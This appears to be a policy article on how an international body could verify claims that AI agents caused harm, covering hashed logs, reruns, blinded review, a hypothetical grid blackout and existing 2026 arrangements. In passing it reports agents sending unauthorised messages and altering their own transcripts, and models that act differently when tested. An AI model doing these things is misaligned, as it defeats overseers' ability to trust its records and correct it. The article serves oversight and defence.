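The group also expects AI capabilities to change every six to 24 months, so inspection methods would need constant revision. Capability tests are especially likely to go out of date, and Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know how to make them valid, reliable and comprehensive. Methods for preserving a file and proving that nobody has changed it should last longer. An AI treaty could fix the inspectors' rights and leave the technical methods to a manual that the staff can revise.

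Firms and governments will guard their secrets, and the UN advisers suggest ways to verify a claim without exposing those secrets. One is confidential computing, in which protected hardware processes data that even the machine's owner cannot read. Another is a data centre that several parties run jointly. But chips with built-in verification are not yet widely available. For most incidents, it would be enough to have a supervised reading room where inspectors can read everything relevant but take away only what they need.

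### Starting a check and saving the evidence

An international inspectorate needs a way to start work when no government wants to make an accusation. The Uppsala group proposes automatic triggers, so that unusual computing activity could prompt a challenge inspection. A system that monitored 1,000 data centres and wrongly flagged each one on 1% of days would produce about 300 false alarms a month, more than inspectors could visit. It would probably also miss an agent attacking a power grid, because one agent uses very little of a large data centre's computing power.

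Victims are a better source of alerts. The affected government, a damaged company, the developer and the developer's home government should be able to request a check, and the verifier's director should be able to open one on public evidence. A government that asks the verifier to confirm its own emergency should have to give it access to government records as a condition of the check. This would prevent the kind of bargaining that kept the UN team out of Khan al-Assal for months.

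Ortega would define an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a developer's "national security case", a structured argument that its system does not endanger national security. The developer would have to write this case before publishing anything, and then report any incident. For example, if it had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and then found the model coaching someone to attack an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if the power supply was not disrupted.

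Ortega's rule gives companies a clear test and catches near misses. It also rewards them for claiming as little as possible, so he suggests that the agency review the documents first. He applies the rule only to models released to the public. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an internal research model, so an international verifier would need a rule that also covers testing.

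Once someone requests a check, the verifier should order everyone who may hold evidence to stop deleting it. That includes the victim, the developer, and the companies that rent out servers. They should keep:

- logs and full transcripts of what the system did
- the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model
- its instructions, tools and settings
- network and payment records that might show who was using it.

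Storage is not a serious obstacle. A million transcripts of a million tokens each, at roughly four characters a token, would take about four terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take two terabytes. The weights could stay encrypted on the developer's premises, since a copy at the verifier's office would be a target for thieves.

It is harder to decide how long routine records must be kept. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' unauthorised messages in late May, but the outside investigators did not arrive until the end of July, so a 30-day retention limit could have destroyed roughly the first month of evidence. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That would also be a reasonable minimum for agents inside AI companies, with all deletion stopped from the start of a check until the verifier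 closes the case.

Holders of evidence should also send the verifier cryptographic hashes immediately. A hash reveals nothing useful about the file, so a company's lawyers would have little reason to delay sending it. If the company adds a secret random number to each transcript, to stop anyone guessing the contents, and hashes each one separately, it can later disclose one transcript and prove that it is unchanged while keeping the others private. The verifier would also notice a missing transcript, because its hash would be on the list.

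A hash cannot show that a record was true when the hash was made, and some of OpenAI's agents had altered their own transcripts. Developers could reduce the risk of such tampering by sending hashes to an outside depository every ten minutes during normal work. An agent or employee would then have only minutes to rewrite a record undetected.

### Testing the evidence

Investigators should be able to rerun the same model in a copy of the original environment. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, they would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so a brief demonstration by the developer is not enough. Reproducing the behaviour shows that the model is capable of it, but not that it occurred during the reported incident. Failure to reproduce it may mean only that a setting was different, or that the model detected that it was being tested.

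At least two teams should read the evidence separately, without knowing which company or government it concerns. Just as the OPCW uses blank and control samples, the verifier could mix in ordinary and altered transcripts for which it already knows the correct findings. If a team finds sabotage in a harmless transcript, its other findings deserve less trust. The teams should use AI tools from different developers, and none should use the suspected model. Blinding would be imperfect, because reviewers can sometimes recognize a developer from its model's style, but the verifier could still use the control transcripts to measure how often each team is wrong.

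A verifier should then make four separate findings:

- Harm occurred. Victims' records and independent measurements can usually show this.
- An AI system caused it. Investigators have to connect the system's actions to the damage and exclude human hackers and ordinary faults.
- The system acted without human direction. This means that nobody told it to do the harmful thing, even if somebody started it and gave it another task.
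- A named party is responsible. That might be the person who ran the system, the company that failed to contain it, or a state that ordered an attack.

Suppose that the evidence makes harm 99% likely. If harm occurred, there is a 90% chance that AI caused it. If AI caused it, there is a 70% chance that it acted without direction, and if all that is true, an 80% chance that a particular company is responsible. The chance that the whole story is true is

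0.99 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50.

A government could therefore announce a story in which every step looks likely and still be wrong half the time.

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a sensible standard for early findings on harm and cause, because other possible victims need a warning. Naming a responsible party should require clear and convincing evidence, since sanctions or force may follow. The verifier should also be able to answer "not determined" on one question and still report its findings on the others.

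The verifier, rather than the company or government under examination, should decide what to remove from the published report. The owner of a secret could object and explain why, and the report would state what kind of material had been removed. By contrast, OpenAI had the final say over redactions in METR and Redwood's report.

Aviation offers a good model for publishing disagreement. Investigators send their draft report to the other countries involved, which normally have 60 days to comment. If the investigators reject a comment, the country that made it can have it attached to the final report. An AI verifier should give its own staff the same right, so that an objection like Ian Henderson's, which became public through a leak, can appear in the report itself.

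### A blackout, from the first hour to day thirty

In this invented case, breakers open at a dozen substations one night and two million people lose electricity. Within the hour, the government declares an emergency and takes control of internet services. It says an AI agent has escaped from a foreign company's tests and attacked the grid. A verifier with all the powers above already exists, and the government asks it to investigate.

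| Time | New evidence | What the verifier could say | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Internet traffic has collapsed in the region, and neighbouring countries recorded a jump in grid frequency | Part of the country has lost power | The cause |
| Hour 24 | The operator's logs show that an engineer's account opened the breakers | The logs point to deliberate commands rather than a fault | Whether the logs are genuine, who used the account, and whether AI was involved |
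| Day 3 | The commands came through a rented server abroad, and none have arrived since the operator closed the account | An intruder used this server, and this route is closed | What was running on the server, and whether other routes exist |
| Day 7 | The server's disk contains part of an agent's transcript, which matches the AI company's hashed records | There are reasonable grounds to believe that an agent running the company's model opened the breakers | Who started it, and what they told it to do |
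| Day 14 | The recovered instructions ask only for a search for security weaknesses, but in reruns the agent opens breakers in 9 of 200 attempts | The agent can do this without an order | Whether someone gave an order during six hours missing from the transcript |
| Day 30 | The user was an ordinary customer with a stolen payment card, and the company's test records show no connection | An AI system caused the blackout, but the evidence does not support the claim that it escaped from the company's tests | Who the customer was, and whether that person wanted a blackout |

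The hashes from the first hour make the match on day seven much stronger evidence. The company had committed to its records before anyone found the server, so it could not have written them to fit what was on the disk. The government owned the grid and could have altered the operator's logs, but it did not control the server's disk or the company's records.

Evidence that is independent of the government does not prove the government innocent. One of its officials could have rented the server with a stolen card and staged the attack to gain emergency powers. The verifier would have found no evidence of this, but could not rule it out by day 30.

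The reruns on day 14 don't settle whether someone directed the agent to cause the blackout. The agent opened the breakers in 9 of 200 runs, or 4.5%. If an agent ordered to cause a blackout would succeed 90% of the time, and 100 people innocently run such searches for every saboteur, there would be 100 × 0.045 = 4.5 accidental blackouts for every 0.9 deliberate ones. The chance that this one was accidental would then be 4.5 ÷ 5.4, or about 83%. With ten innocent users for each saboteur, it would be 33%. Nobody knows the real ratio, so the verifier should publish the rerun results and mark human direction "not determined".

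Real evidence would probably arrive more slowly. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the Spanish government took until 17 June to report that it had found no evidence of a cyberattack. Aviation investigators must normally issue a preliminary report within 30 days, but it need not name a cause. A verifier that promised a complete answer in that time would be under pressure to guess.

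The government would have held emergency powers throughout, but on day three the verifier could have reported that the known route into the grid was closed. Parliament or the courts could then have asked why the government still needed control of the internet. A mandate should therefore let inspectors report whether an attack is continuing, which is a factual question, and leave politicians to judge what powers the danger justifies.

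### What exists in late 2026

The EU has the strongest existing powers over companies. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, writes that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027, and that near misses would not count. Developers of the largest general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission can also demand documents from these developers and test their models itself.

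Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to CNA. She may be right when the task is to find out what a company's model did, if the Commission has enough skilled staff and uses its powers. The Act would be little help with a blackout claim from a government outside the EU, unless the evidence led to a company the Commission regulates.

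American developers face state laws that require them to report some incidents to a state agency, but these laws do not create an international inspectorate that could check the reports. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its emergency services office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. California's categories mostly require physical injury or a catastrophic risk, so even an attack as large as the one on Hugging Face might not clearly qualify.

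Governments also have technical staff at their AI safety institutes, which formed an international network in 2024 and have run joint tests. The institutes depend on cooperation for access. CNA reported that the Trump administration had blocked American companies from giving Britain's institute early access to models and lifted the block only in October 2026. Institutes from uninvolved countries would be the best available team for a government that wanted outsiders to examine a blackout. But that government would have to invite them, and its rivals might think the institutes were acting for foreign states.

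In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. Ortega describes a similar arrangement in nuclear power, where American regulators responded to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident by keeping at least two inspectors at every plant. Those inspectors worked for a regulator with legal powers, whereas a company can change the terms on which it admits an evaluator. Six companies also signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September, but it is voluntary and has no formal enforcement.

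The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that both governments announced it in nearly the same words, except that Washington wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where Beijing wrote "AI". Just before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public documents did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident, or what should follow an alert.

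The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked how the US or China would assure the other that an AI agent's intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A message through the channel between them would offer only the suspected government's word. The message would be more convincing if that government had already given hashes of the agent's logs to a neutral depository and agreed to open the logs later.

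| Arrangement | Could it check a company's claim? | Could it check a government's claim? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for companies it covers | Only the part that depends on those companies' records |
| California and New York laws | Partly, by requiring reports | No |
| AI safety institutes | Yes, with access from the company | Yes, if the government invites them |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, within the agreed terms | Only from the company's side |
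| White House accord | Possibly, through its auditors | No |
| US–China channel | No | It can carry questions and answers, but not verify them |

A UN commission of inquiry could examine a government's claim without that government's consent, but it would have no right to enter the country and would need to recruit AI specialists. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also assess evidence, but it cannot compel anyone to provide it. The panel blamed the Hugging Face attack on a combination of a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

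A new treaty body with inspection rights looks unlikely soon. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Shenzhen, he and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

Some of the groundwork needs no treaty. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools and thought that independent researchers could soon build an AI version of its open-source database, which collects news, publications and other public material for analysts to check. She rated mandatory inventories of data-centre hardware much less feasible, because they would need a central authority with the power to demand them. A public database could preserve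 what governments and companies said in the first hours, before they had time to change their accounts, though it would not give inspectors access to a company's logs or a grid operator's control room. A depository for hashes could also start with a few willing companies.
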